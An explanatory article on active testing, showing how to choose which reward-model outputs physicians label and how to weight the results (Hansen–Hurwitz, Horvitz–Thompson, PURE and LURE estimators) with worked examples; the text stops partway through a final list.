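# Active testing: choosing which model outputs experts should label, and weighting the results

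## The problem: measuring a model's error with few expert labels

Active testing is a statistical method for estimating how often a machine-learning model is wrong when it has too many outputs to check them all. An auditor picks outputs at random, giving some a higher chance of selection than others, and then corrects the estimate for those unequal chances. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) named the method in *Active Testing* and tried it mainly on image classifiers. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) extended it to language models. The method is most useful where only a specialist can tell a good output from a bad one, as with a reward model for medical answers.

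A reward model scores outputs the way human judges would. Developers use its scores to train other models or to rank their answers. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, each labelled with the answer a judge preferred. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes for medical answers. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that this formula assigns high probability to the choices the judges made. For a new pair, the reward model's preference is the answer with the higher score.

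That preference can be close to worthless in a specialist field. Geng and colleagues had licensed physicians adjudicate 795 medical test cases. Two existing reward models matched the physicians' ranking 59% and 51% of the time, little better than chance, while the team's own model reached 87%. Reward models that rank high on a general benchmark can also do badly. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses derived from their own papers, then tested the top three reward models available on the public benchmark RewardBench against those ratings. The best of the three picked the hypothesis that the scientist rated higher in 53% of pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty. Finding out how far to trust a reward model on medical questions therefore requires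 physicians' judgments.

### Pool, labels and loss

Suppose a developer has a large set of pairs of medical answers. The reward model prefers one answer in each pair. A physician who does not see the scores decides which answer is better, and this decision, the label, stands in for the truth. Each pair is an item, the whole finite set of N items is the pool, and the label budget M is the number of items that physicians have time to label. The loss on item i, written ℓ_i, is 1 if the physician disagrees with the reward model and 0 if not. The quantity to estimate is the pool risk, the average loss over the pool:

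R = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_N) / N

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses the same definition of pool risk and distinguishes it from the population risk, the average over every item that might arise. The pool risk is a fixed number, and labelling all N items would reveal it exactly.

Physicians are an imperfect standard of truth. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected three independent physician judgements on each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers, and all three agreed on only 55% of the pairs. Physicians' choices matched the original lay users' choices 60 to 64% of the time, so using a cheaper panel of laypeople would have changed what was measured. The question physicians are asked also matters. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices by clinicians and found that preference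 was a poor guide to safety. The model ranked first on preference received failing marks for harmlessness in 18% of ratings, although the models did not all face the same mix of cases. A pool risk based on the question "which answer is better?" is therefore a rate of disagreement about preference, not a rate of dangerous mistakes.

Expert labels are scarcer when each one takes more care. For *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians each compared 120 pairs of model answers in about an hour and a half, or 45 seconds a pair. Geng and colleagues' physicians checked each answer against a detailed list of criteria and needed about 30 minutes a pair. At that pace, 200 pairs take 100 hours and 10,000 pairs take 5,000. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.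 At those rates, 200 labels cost $11,000 to $25,000 and 10,000 cost at least half a million dollars. At 45 seconds a pair, physicians could label all 10,000 in 125 hours, and there would be much less reason to choose carefully which pairs to label.

### A worked pool of 10,000 pairs

A model's errors are rarely spread evenly over a pool. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models' judgements of medical answers with the consensus of two clinicians. Agreement ranged across the models from 43 to 78% on spine cases and from 69 to 86% on obesity cases. The invented pool below is uneven in the same way, but more so.

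| Group | Pairs | Physician disagrees with reward model | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 6.8% | 680 |

The pool risk is 680/10,000, or 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of the disagreements are in a tenth of the pool. The auditor can sort the pairs into the two groups before any labelling, perhaps because the reward model's two scores are close on the hard pairs. The auditor does not know the disagreement rate in either group. Each pair has one settled label, such as the majority view of a small panel. The budget is 200 labels.

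### What 200 uniform labels buy

An estimate from 200 labels can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is systematic error, the difference between the true pool risk and the average estimate the auditor would get by repeating the audit many times with fresh samples. Variance measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. Its square root, the standard error, is in the same units as the estimate and gives the typical distance between a single estimate and that average. When there is no bias, the average equals the true pool risk, so the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error.

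Uniform sampling, the baseline for everything that follows, gives every pair the same chance of selection and reports the plain average of the losses. It has no bias. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, its standard error is close to

√(R(1 − R)/M) = √(0.068 × 0.932/200) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. (Drawing without replacement lowers the figure very slightly, from 1.78 to 1.76, because the sample uses up 2% of the pool.) About 19 samples in 20 will land within two standard errors of the truth, which here means anywhere from 3.2% to 10.4%. One auditor could report 4% and another 10% after following the same procedure on the same reward model. Nor could an audit of this size reliably tell a reward model with a 5% error rate from one with 8%.

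The standard error shrinks only with the square root of M, so halving it takes roughly four times as many labels, and bringing it down to half a percentage point takes about 2,000. This is inefficient because physicians spend nine tenths of their time on easy pairs, where the reward model is almost always right. An average sample of 200 contains 180 easy pairs, which yield between three and four disagreements, and 20 hard pairs, which yield ten. The number of hard pairs also varies by chance from sample to sample, which accounts for about a third of the variance.

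Published evaluations often omit error bars, and *evalci* (2026) criticizes the literature for largely treating scores as exact measurements. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to which questions an evaluation includes from the variance due to randomness in the model's answers. A reward model that always gives the same answer the same score has no variance of the second kind, so the 1.8-point standard error comes entirely from the choice of pairs. It applies only to estimates of the error on this pool. If the pool were itself a random sample, an estimate of the population risk would have a standard error of about 0.25 points even with all 10,000 labels.

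### Hand-picked pairs

If physicians labelled only the hard pairs, which hold most of the errors, the result would overstate the model's error. With 200 hard pairs, the expected result is 50%, more than seven times the true pool risk. Labelling all 1,000 hard pairs would eliminate sampling error, but the result would be exactly 50%, still 43 percentage points too high. Kossen and colleagues warn that choosing the points where a model is least certain causes the same problem, because those points tend to be harder than average. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, showed the effect in an experiment where they held a neural network fixed and selected images of handwritten digits for labelling by a rule that favours informative ones. The plain average over the selected images overstated the network's error, and weighted averages removed the bias.

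Choosing pairs for convenience can also bias the estimate downwards. A busy panel can label short answers about common complaints quickly, so an auditor who wants 200 labels by Friday may well send those. If they all come from the easy group, the expected result is 2%, with a standard error of about 1 point. This is the more dangerous of the two mistakes because the result looks reliable but is 4.8 points too low. Its standard error is smaller than that of uniform sampling, and repeating the audit would give much the same answer. Weighting the results afterwards would not help, because it cannot account for pairs that had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues derive that a weighted estimate falls short by the total loss on the excluded items divided by N. Here that is 500/10,000, or 5 points, which leaves an estimate centred on 1.8%. Convenient pairs could also be the ones where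 the reward model does badly, so without known selection probabilities the auditor cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### The idea of active testing

Active testing also selects pairs at random, but with unequal probabilities. Before each draw, the auditor gives every unlabelled pair a nonzero probability of selection, which is higher where the reward model seems likely to be wrong (often based on a second model's prediction of the physician's choice). The physician then labels the pair that is drawn. Because the auditor knows the probabilities, they can correct for the oversampling of hard pairs by giving each result a weight that falls as its probability of selection rises. The weighted estimate is unbiased however well the probabilities are chosen, but good probabilities reduce its variance and bad ones can raise it above that of uniform sampling. In Kossen and colleagues'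 larger image-classification experiments, active testing matched the precision of uniform sampling with about a quarter of the labels on the simpler datasets and about half on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes.

### Why active learning rules do not carry over

Active testing is easily confused with active learning, an older field that also chooses which items to label. Active learning uses the labels to train a better model, whereas active testing uses them to estimate the error of a model that stays fixed. Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why auditors should not borrow active learning's selection rules.

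A label can be uncertain because the model has seen too little data, or because competent physicians disagree about the answer. Popular active learning rules favor the first kind of uncertainty and avoid the second, because a label that could go either way teaches a model very little. An audit cannot avoid such items. If the hard pairs in the worked pool are hard because physicians are divided, they still contribute 500 of the 680 disagreements, and a rule that avoids them neglects most of what the audit is meant to measure. Kossen and colleagues tested this on an image classifier. They compared mutual information, a standard active learning score that counts only the uncertainty more data could remove, with predictive entropy, which counts all of it. Entropy gave more accurate estimates of error, even when the classifier's own predictions were the only guide.

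The two tasks also have different goals. A good rule for testing only has to make the error estimate precise, while a good rule for active learning has to minimise the model's error at the end of training, which involves other considerations.

Selection bias can help in training. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error looks too low. Selecting unusually hard examples makes the error look too high, and the two distortions partly cancel. Farquhar and colleagues found that removing the selection bias improved a linear regression, which had little capacity to overfit, but gave similar or slightly worse results when they trained neural networks. In an audit, the model is no longer learning from the labels, so there is no overfitting for the selection bias to offset, and all of the bias ends up in the reported error rate.

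## How weights remove the bias of unequal selection

The proof that weighting removes the bias of unequal selection is two lines long when the auditor samples with replacement, so that the same item can be drawn more than once, but it requires more care when each item leaves the pool after an expert labels it.

### Drawing with replacement

Give each item i in the pool an acquisition probability q_i, with all N probabilities adding up to 1. The auditor makes M independent draws from this acquisition distribution. Write L_m for the loss on the item that comes up at draw m, and q_m for the probability that item had. The estimate is the average of the losses after dividing each by N times its probability:

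R̂ = (1/M) × Σ_m L_m/(N q_m)

The factor 1/(N q_m) is the importance weight. Under uniform sampling, every q_m is 1/N, so every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the plain average. An item with five times the uniform probability gets a weight of one fifth.

To see that the estimate is unbiased, take the expected value of a single term, which is the sum over all items of the probability of drawing the item times the result if it comes up:

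E[L_m/(N q_m)] = Σ_i q_i × ℓ_i/(N q_i)

= (1/N) × Σ_i ℓ_i = R

The probabilities cancel, whatever they were. An average of M such terms has the same expected value, R. Because the draws are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of one term divided by M:

Var(R̂) = (1/M) × [(1/N²) × Σ_i ℓ_i²/q_i − R²]

The choice of q therefore affects only the variance, through the sum of each item's squared loss divided by its probability. This sum is small when the items with large losses also have large probabilities.

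In the worked pool, suppose the auditor splits the draws evenly between the two groups. Each of the 9,000 easy pairs then has probability 1/18,000 and weight 1.8, and each of the 1,000 hard pairs has probability 1/2,000 and weight 0.2. Disagreements occur in 2% of easy draws and count as 1.8 each, while those in the hard group occur in 50% of draws and count as 0.2 each. The expected estimate is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.068, the true pool risk. The variance formula gives a standard error of 1.37 percentage points for 200 labels, against 1.78 for uniform sampling with replacement, which would need about 336 labels to match it. A poor split makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the auditor gave the hard group only one draw in a hundred, the standard error would be 5.1 points.

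Henderson (2006), in *Estimating the Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator*, traces the method to Hansen and Hurwitz, who introduced sampling with unequal probabilities in 1943. Statisticians still call the formula above the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a Penn State statistics course page, gives a typical use. To estimate the number of job openings in a city, a surveyor samples firms. Most firms are small but most openings are in large ones, so the surveyor gives large firms a higher chance of selection and divides each firm's count by its chance of selection. Platforms now use the same weights on their own content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies them to samples that a machine-learning score helps to select and a language model labels. If the score becomes less accurate over time, the confidence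 interval can widen, but the weights still correct for the selection.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, applied weighted sampling from a pool to testing predictive models. In one experiment they trained a spam filter on email received up to February 2008 and estimated its error on later email, which was about 2.5%. Seventy labels drawn with unequal probabilities gave an estimate roughly as accurate as 200 drawn uniformly. The probabilities were based on the filter's own confidence, so the method can fail when a model is overconfident. A naïve Bayes classifier, a simple model prone to overconfidence, got several test items wrong while almost certain of its answers. The procedure rarely drew those items, so its estimates were worse than those from uniform sampling.

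Their estimator differs from Hansen and Hurwitz's in one respect. Instead of dividing the weighted losses by M, it divides them by the sum of the weights:

R̂ = Σ_m (L_m/q_m) / Σ_m (1/q_m)

The result is a true weighted average, so it always lies within the range of the observed losses. It is no longer exactly unbiased, because the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. But the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√M, so in a large enough sample the bias hardly matters. Survey statisticians call this normalised version the Hájek estimator. *Worth Weighting* (2017) notes that it often has a smaller mean squared error, which combines variance and squared bias, than the unbiased version. If a sample happens to contain many items with large weights, the unbiased estimate comes out too high even when every item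 has the same loss.

Whether normalising helps in an audit depends on which outcome the auditor counts. With the even split in the worked pool, the normalised estimate of the disagreement rate has a standard error of about 1.49 points, slightly worse than the unbiased estimate's 1.37. Most losses are 0, and an item with zero loss adds nothing to the unbiased estimate, whatever its weight. If the auditor instead estimates the rate of agreement, 93.2%, nearly every item contributes its full weight. The unbiased estimate's standard error then rises to 6 points, and some samples give agreement rates above 100%, while the normalised estimate's standard error stays at 1.49. An auditor who uses unbiased weights should therefore count the rarer outcome, which for a good reward model is the error.

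### Inclusion probabilities and coin flips

A different way to weight a sample ignores the individual draws and asks how likely each item was to end up in the sample at all. This is its inclusion probability, π_i. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, used it to extend unequal-probability sampling to samples in which no item appears twice. Their estimator adds up the losses of the sampled items, each divided by its inclusion probability, and divides the total by N:

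R̂ = (1/N) × Σ_{i in sample} ℓ_i/π_i

Item i contributes ℓ_i/π_i with probability π_i and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is ℓ_i. This holds for any sampling scheme in which every π_i is above zero.

The simplest such scheme gives each item its own independent coin flip, which comes up heads with probability π_i. The auditor sends every item that lands heads to the experts. The variance is then

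Var(R̂) = (1/N²) × Σ_i ℓ_i² × (1 − π_i)/π_i

To split about 200 labels evenly between easy and hard pairs in the worked pool, the auditor selects each easy pair independently with probability 1/90 and each hard pair with probability 1/10. The standard error is 1.43 points. The auditor can choose the whole batch at once but cannot fix its size. The number of labels averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 14, so a panel booked for 200 pairs could easily receive 175 or 225.

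Part of the variance comes from this changing sample size. In an example from Penn State, three farms produce 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. A surveyor draws two farms with replacement, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Across the nine possible samples, both estimators have an expected value of exactly 42, but the variance is 34.67 for Hansen–Hurwitz and 146.46 for Horvitz–Thompson. When the same farm is drawn twice, the Horvitz–Thompson formula counts it only once, so the estimate drops.

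Schemes that fix the sample size avoid the fluctuation but complicate the mathematics. With independent coin flips, the chance that items i and j are both in the sample is π_i × π_j. With a fixed size it generally is not, because including one item leaves less room for another. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) points out that a design without replacement is a probability distribution over 2^N possible samples. The variance of the standard estimators depends only on the inclusion probabilities of single items and of pairs, but Henderson describes the pair probabilities as usually difficult to calculate. The difficulty becomes much worse if the auditor revises the probabilities after every label, because an item's inclusion probability then depends on every sequence of labels that might have occurred, including labels that nobody has collected.

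### Why the same weights fail without replacement

Auditors want to revise the probabilities as they go, because early labels show where the reward model makes mistakes. They also don't need a second label on a pair whose answer is settled. With the even split in the worked pool, about five of 200 draws with replacement would repeat an earlier one. The natural procedure is to draw one item, have an expert label it, remove it from the pool, recalculate the probabilities of the remaining items so that they add up to 1, and draw again.

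It is tempting to keep the weight 1/(N q_m), with q_m now the probability of the item at the moment of its draw. This gives an estimate that is too low. From the second draw on, the auditor can select only from the items that remain, so the expected value of the weighted loss is

E[L_m/(N q_m), given the earlier draws] = (1/N) × (sum of the losses on the unlabelled items)

The sum leaves out the losses that the experts have already found. In the worked pool, an even split finds 0.26 disagreements per draw on average, and over 200 draws the naive estimate would average 6.54% instead of 6.8%. The shortfall is small because 200 labels use up little of the pool, but it grows as the experts label more of it.

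In a pool of three items, the error is large enough to check by hand. Item A has loss 1, and items B and C have loss 0, so the pool risk is 1/3. The auditor can label two items and suspects A, so on the first draw A has probability 0.5, and B and C have 0.25 each. The auditor then rescales the remaining probabilities for the second draw. If A was drawn first, B and C have probability 1/2 each. If B was drawn first, A has probability 2/3 and C has 1/3.

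A is in the sample unless the auditor draws B and C, which happens with probability 2 × 0.25 × 1/3 = 1/6. The plain average is 1/2 whenever A is in the sample, so its expected value is 5/6 × 1/2 = 0.417, which is too high. The naive weights overcorrect. If A comes first, its weight is 1/(3 × 0.5) = 2/3 and the estimate is half of that, or 1/3. If A comes second, its weight is 1/(3 × 2/3) = 1/2 and the estimate is 1/4. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3, so the expected value is 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.25.

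### PURE: adding back what the auditor already knows

Since the missing losses are ones the experts have already labelled, the auditor can simply add them back. Farquhar and colleagues build their first estimator this way and call it the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. Each draw produces its own estimate of the pool risk:

a_1 = L_1/(N q_1)

a_2 = L_1/N + L_2/(N q_2)

a_3 = (L_1 + L_2)/N + L_3/(N q_3)

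and so on. The first part of each term is the exact contribution of the items labelled so far. The second part estimates the contribution of all the others from a single draw, and its expected value is their total loss divided by N. The two parts add up to R in expectation, whatever the earlier draws were. PURE is the average of a_1 to a_M.

The loss from draw m appears once with its importance weight and then again, divided by N, in each of the M − m later terms. Collecting these gives it a total weight of

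1/(N q_m) + (M − m)/N

In the three-item pool, A's weight is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. The estimates are 1/2 and 1/4 respectively, and their expected value is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, which is correct.

*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) describes survey-sampling estimators that Raj published in 1956, which also sum the items already drawn and estimate the remainder from the next draw. Unlike these estimators, PURE lets an audit change the probabilities from one draw to the next in response to the labels.

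A defect of PURE is that it weights early items more than late ones even under uniform sampling, where there is nothing to correct. The weight of draw m is then 1 + (M − 2m + 1)/N. For 200 labels from the worked pool, the weights run from 1.02 down to 0.98, which is harmless. But if experts label all three items in the small pool in a uniformly random order, the weights are 5/3, 1 and 1/3. PURE then gives 0.556, 0.333 or 0.111 depending on whether A came first, second or third, even though the auditor knows every loss and could calculate the mean exactly.

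### LURE: making the order matter less

The cause is the equal average over terms of unequal quality. The first term extrapolates from one item to the whole pool, while a late term contains many known losses and extrapolates only to what remains. Any weighted average of the a_m is also unbiased, as long as the auditor fixes the weights without looking at the data. Farquhar and colleagues use this freedom to define the levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE:

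R̂_LURE = (1/M) × Σ_m c_m a_m

They choose the constants c_m so that the final weight on a loss has an expected value of 1 at every draw. Call that final weight v_m. Collecting terms as before gives

v_m = c_m/(N q_m) + (c_{m+1} + … + c_M)/N

At draw m there are N − m + 1 unlabelled items. The expected value of 1/q_m is the sum over those items of q × 1/q, which is simply their number. The requirement that v_m average 1 is therefore

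c_m × (N − m + 1)/N + (c_{m+1} + … + c_M)/N = 1

For the last draw the second part is empty, so c_M = N/(N − M + 1). Subtracting the equation for draw m + 1 from the equation for draw m gives (N − m + 1) c_m = (N − m − 1) c_{m+1}, and working backwards from the last draw gives

c_m = N(N − M)/((N − m)(N − m + 1))

These constants rise with m, so later terms count for more, and they add up to M. Substituting them into the expression for v_m produces the form that auditors use:

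R̂_LURE = (1/M) × Σ_m v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

The quantity (N − m + 1) q_m is the ratio of the item's probability to the uniform probability over the items still in the pool. If the two probabilities are equal, the last bracket is zero and the weight is 1, so under uniform sampling LURE is the plain average. If experts label the entire pool, M = N and every weight is again 1, whatever the acquisition probabilities, so LURE equals the pool risk. If they label only part of the pool, the fraction (N − M)/(N − m) pulls the weights towards 1. On the first of 200 draws from the worked pool, an even split gives a hard pair a weight of 0.216 and an easy pair 1.784, close to the 0.2 and 1.8 of sampling with replacement. The standard error is about 1.36 points, compared with 1.37 with replacement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML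 Assisted Sampling* also found that sampling with and without replacement gave similar estimates in large populations, typically with slightly less variance without replacement.

In the three-item pool, A's weight is 1 + (1/2) × (2/3 − 1) = 5/6 if it comes first and 1/(2 × 2/3) = 3/4 if it comes second. Halving these weights gives the LURE estimates below.

| Order of the two draws | Probability | Plain average | Naive weights | PURE | LURE |
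|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| A, C | 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| B, A | 1/6 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| C, A | 1/6 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| B, C | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

No single path gives 1/3 under LURE; only the average over all of them does. The standard error is 0.150 for LURE and 0.186 for PURE, while uniform sampling of two items would have 0.236. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that the errors of the separate terms a_m are uncorrelated, so that the variance around the pool risk is

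Var(R̂_LURE) = (1/M²) × Σ_m c_m² V_m

where V_m is the expected variance of L_m/(N q_m) given the earlier draws. PURE has the same formula with every c_m equal to 1. LURE's variance is never the larger of the two provided that the V_m, after an adjustment for the shrinking pool, do not increase as the audit goes on. A sensible acquisition rule should satisfy this, because it tends to find the large losses early and improves as labels come in.

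The weights average 1 in expectation, but not necessarily in a given sample. On the path A, B, they are 5/6 and 1, which sum to 11/6 rather than 2. (Contrary to the paper's appendix, only the c_m always sum to M, not the v_m.) LURE, like the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, is therefore sensitive to whether the auditor counts errors or correct answers.

LURE still depends slightly on the order of the draws. A sample of A and B gives 0.417 if A came first and 0.375 if B did, although both contain the same two losses. *Unordering of Estimators in Sampling Theory* credits Pathak with noticing in 1961 that averaging over the possible orders improves any estimator of this kind. Here the average, weighted by the probability of each order, is 0.4, and the standard error falls from 0.150 to 0.149. In a real audit, the gain is too small to justify the computation. Two hundred labels have too many possible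 orders to enumerate, and if the auditor retrains a surrogate model after each label, every order has its own sequence of probabilities.

### What the proof requires

In the proof that each a_m is unbiased, everything before draw m is held fixed, so the acquisition probabilities may depend on any label the auditor already has. Suppose that in the three-item pool, the auditor draws B or C first, finds an agreement, and raises A's probability on the second draw from 2/3 to 0.9. The combined probability of the paths on which A comes second rises from 1/3 to 0.45, but the estimate on those paths falls from 0.375 to 0.278. The product is 0.125 in both cases, so the expected value of the whole estimate does not change.

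The selection probabilities must not depend on the label that the draw is about to reveal. In Kossen and colleagues' procedure, the auditor draws an item from the current distribution, obtains its label, calculates the loss and the weight, and only then updates the surrogate. It is safest to save q_m when the item is drawn, because the updated surrogate would give a different probability. Replacing items afterwards breaks the same rule. If a physician declines to judge a pair and the auditor draws a substitute, the recorded probability no longer describes that pair's chance of entering the estimate.

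The number of labels must not depend on the results either, because M appears in the constants c_m. Suppose an auditor of the three-item pool stops after one label if it shows an error and otherwise collects a second. With M = 1, A has a weight of 2/3, so the auditor stops early with an estimate of 0.667 half the time. These early stops contribute 0.333 to the expected value and the two-label samples contribute 0.125, for a total of 0.458. The true value is 0.333, so the estimate is biased even though every weight is correct for the sample size the auditor reports.

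Finally, every unlabelled item must have a non-zero probability at every draw. Farquhar and colleagues show that permanently excluding items lowers the expected PURE or LURE estimate by the excluded items' total loss divided by N. Excluding A from the three-item pool makes every estimate 0, a bias of −1/3, while excluding C causes no bias because its loss is 0. When every loss is 0 or 1, leaving 100 pairs out of a pool of 10,000 can lower the expected estimate by at most one percentage point. An auditor might accept this bias for pairs that are illegible or that no available physician is qualified to judge, and report the limit alongside the estimate.

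A fixed ranking biases the estimate far more than a few exclusions do. If the auditor always labels the highest-ranked remaining pair, that pair has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. LURE's weights are then 0.02 or less in the worked pool, and if the top 200 pairs are all hard ones, the expected estimate is about 0.5% instead of 6.8%. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either converting the ranking scores to probabilities with a softmax, which gives every pair a positive probability, or drawing uniformly with a small probability ε and following the ranking otherwise. Either change makes the estimate unbiased again, though a pair whose probability is barely above zero will have a very large weight if the auditor draws it.

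## Which items to label: setting the acquisition distribution

The weighted estimate is unbiased under any acquisition distribution that gives every item a positive probability, so the auditor can choose the distribution purely for precision. When items are sampled with replacement, the variance is (1/M) × [(1/N²) × Σ_i ℓ_i²/q_i − R²], so the auditor has to minimise the sum of the terms ℓ_i²/q_i. A small increase in q_i reduces item i's term at a rate of ℓ_i²/q_i², but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the increase has to come from other items. If the rates differ, the auditor can reduce the sum by moving probability from an item with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. The sum is therefore smallest when the rates are equal, which happens when q_i is proportional to ℓ_i.

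Under this ideal rule the variance is zero. Each probability is ℓ_i/(N R), so every draw gives ℓ_i/(N q_i) = R, and a single label is enough to calculate the pool risk. In the worked pool, the auditor would draw only from the 680 disagreements, with probability 1/680 each, and any of them would give 680/10,000 = 6.8%. The other pairs could have probability zero without causing bias, because they contribute nothing to the total. Farquhar and colleagues prove that PURE and LURE are also exact under this rule, for any number of labels. Kossen and colleagues confirmed it on an image classifier by looking up the true losses in advance. In a real audit the losses aren't known before labeling, but the result shows that the variance comes from the mismatch between the probabilities and the losses.

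### Expected loss or root mean square

Before an expert labels an item, the auditor has at best a probability for each loss it might turn out to have. The quantity to minimise is then the expected variance. The expected squared loss, E[ℓ_i²], takes the place of ℓ_i² in the sum, and the same argument as before gives

q_i ∝ √E[ℓ_i²]

This is the root mean square of the item's loss. In 2010, Sawade and colleagues derived the first such rule for testing predictive models. Their estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so its variance depends on how far each loss lies from the pool risk R. Their rule is therefore q_i ∝ √E[(ℓ_i − R)²].

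Kossen and colleagues (2021) started from the ideal rule, q_i ∝ ℓ_i, and replaced the unknown loss with its expected value, giving q_i ∝ E[ℓ_i]. This rule is not optimal in general. The variance contains the square of the loss, so the auditor has to average the squared loss before minimising. The reverse order gives a different answer whenever the loss on an item is uncertain. Kossen and colleagues nevertheless describe their rule as the best possible for an unbiased estimator of this type, and *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* both repeat that it is optimal.

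Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) make this argument and state the root-mean-square rule in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. They credit the rule to the 2021 paper, but that paper uses expected loss. They also use expected loss in their own runs of LURE because, they say, their losses are never negative. Nonnegative losses remove the need for an absolute value, but not for the square. Their experiments therefore do not compare the two rules. Kossen and colleagues compared their method with Sawade's on a synthetic pool of 45 points, and theirs was more accurate. But the two methods also differed in the estimator, the model that supplied the predictions, and whether they drew with replacement, so the result does not show which rule is better.

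The choice between expected loss and root mean square loss matters most when the loss on an item could be either very small or very large. With squared error and a normally distributed prediction of the label, the root mean square is always between 1 and 1.73 times the expected loss, so the two rules produce similar distributions. With a loss that is either 0 or 1, the ratio has no upper limit.

### A loss of 0 or 1

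Let p_i be the probability that the physician disagrees with the reward model on pair i. Assume these probabilities are calibrated, so 2% of the pairs with p = 0.02 are disagreements. The loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Squaring doesn't change these values, so the expected loss and the expected squared loss are both p_i. The root-mean-square rule is therefore q_i ∝ √p_i, while the expected-loss rule is q_i ∝ p_i.

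The second rule gains nothing at all. Its probabilities are p_i/(N R), so every term p_i/q_i in the sum equals N R. The N terms add up to N²R, and the variance is

(1/M) × (R − R²)

which is exactly the variance of uniform sampling. An auditor with perfectly calibrated probabilities could follow the published rule and do no better than someone who drew pairs blindly. The table compares the rules in the worked pool, for draws with replacement.

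| Rule | Hard pair's probability, relative to an easy pair's | Hard pairs in 200 draws | Weights, easy and hard | Standard error, 200 labels | Labels needed to match 200 uniform ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 20 | 1 and 1 | 1.78 points | 200 |
| Square root of p | 5 | 71 | 1.4 and 0.28 | 1.31 points | 109 |
| Even split | 9 | 100 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.37 points | 119 |
| p itself | 25 | 147 | 3.4 and 0.136 | 1.78 points | 200 |

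Sampling in proportion to p measures the hard group very precisely but draws too few pairs from the easy group, which still holds 180 disagreements. Only 53 of the 200 draws are easy pairs. They contain about one disagreement on average, but some audits will find none and others two or three, and each one found adds 1.7 points to the estimate. Under the square-root rule, the auditor draws 129 easy pairs and finds between two and three disagreements on average, each adding 0.7 points.

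Uniform sampling and sampling by p are in fact mirror images. If the auditor draws in proportion to p raised to some power α, the sum in the variance formula, divided by N², is

(mean of p^α) × (mean of p^(1−α))

Uniform sampling is the case α = 0, and the expected-loss rule is α = 1. Both give the same product, because switching between them only swaps its factors. The product is smallest at α = 1/2.

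A sampling ratio close to the best one works almost as well. In the worked pool, an auditor who makes hard pairs three times as likely as easy ones, instead of the optimal five, needs 117 labels rather than 109. Any ratio between 1 and 25 beats uniform sampling, but a ratio of 50 raises the standard error to 2.3 points. Exaggerated scores can therefore make the estimate less precise than uniform sampling would. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) make the same point about inaccurate uncertainty scores in general, and blend the active probabilities with uniform ones to limit the damage.

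### How much the best rule can save

For a loss of 0 or 1, the smallest attainable variance, as a fraction of the variance of uniform sampling, is

((mean of √p)² − R²)/(R − R²)

The same fraction gives the share of labels needed for equal precision. In the worked pool, the mean of √p is 0.9 × √0.02 + 0.1 × √0.5 = 0.198. Its square is 0.0392, so the fraction is (0.0392 − 0.0046)/(0.068 − 0.0046), or about 0.55. This means 109 well-chosen labels give the same precision as 200 sampled uniformly. At 30 minutes per pair, that saves about 45 hours of physicians' time.

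The saving depends on how much √p varies across the pool. The ratio can also be written as 1 minus the variance of √p divided by R(1 − R). If every pair has the same probability of disagreement, the ratio is 1 and active testing cannot help. If the auditor knows every outcome, each p is 0 or 1 and the ratio is 0. Two variants of the worked pool, both with a pool risk of 6.8%, show how wide the range is:

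- Half the pairs have a 4% disagreement rate and half have 9.6%. The ratio is 0.95, so the auditor still needs 190 labels.
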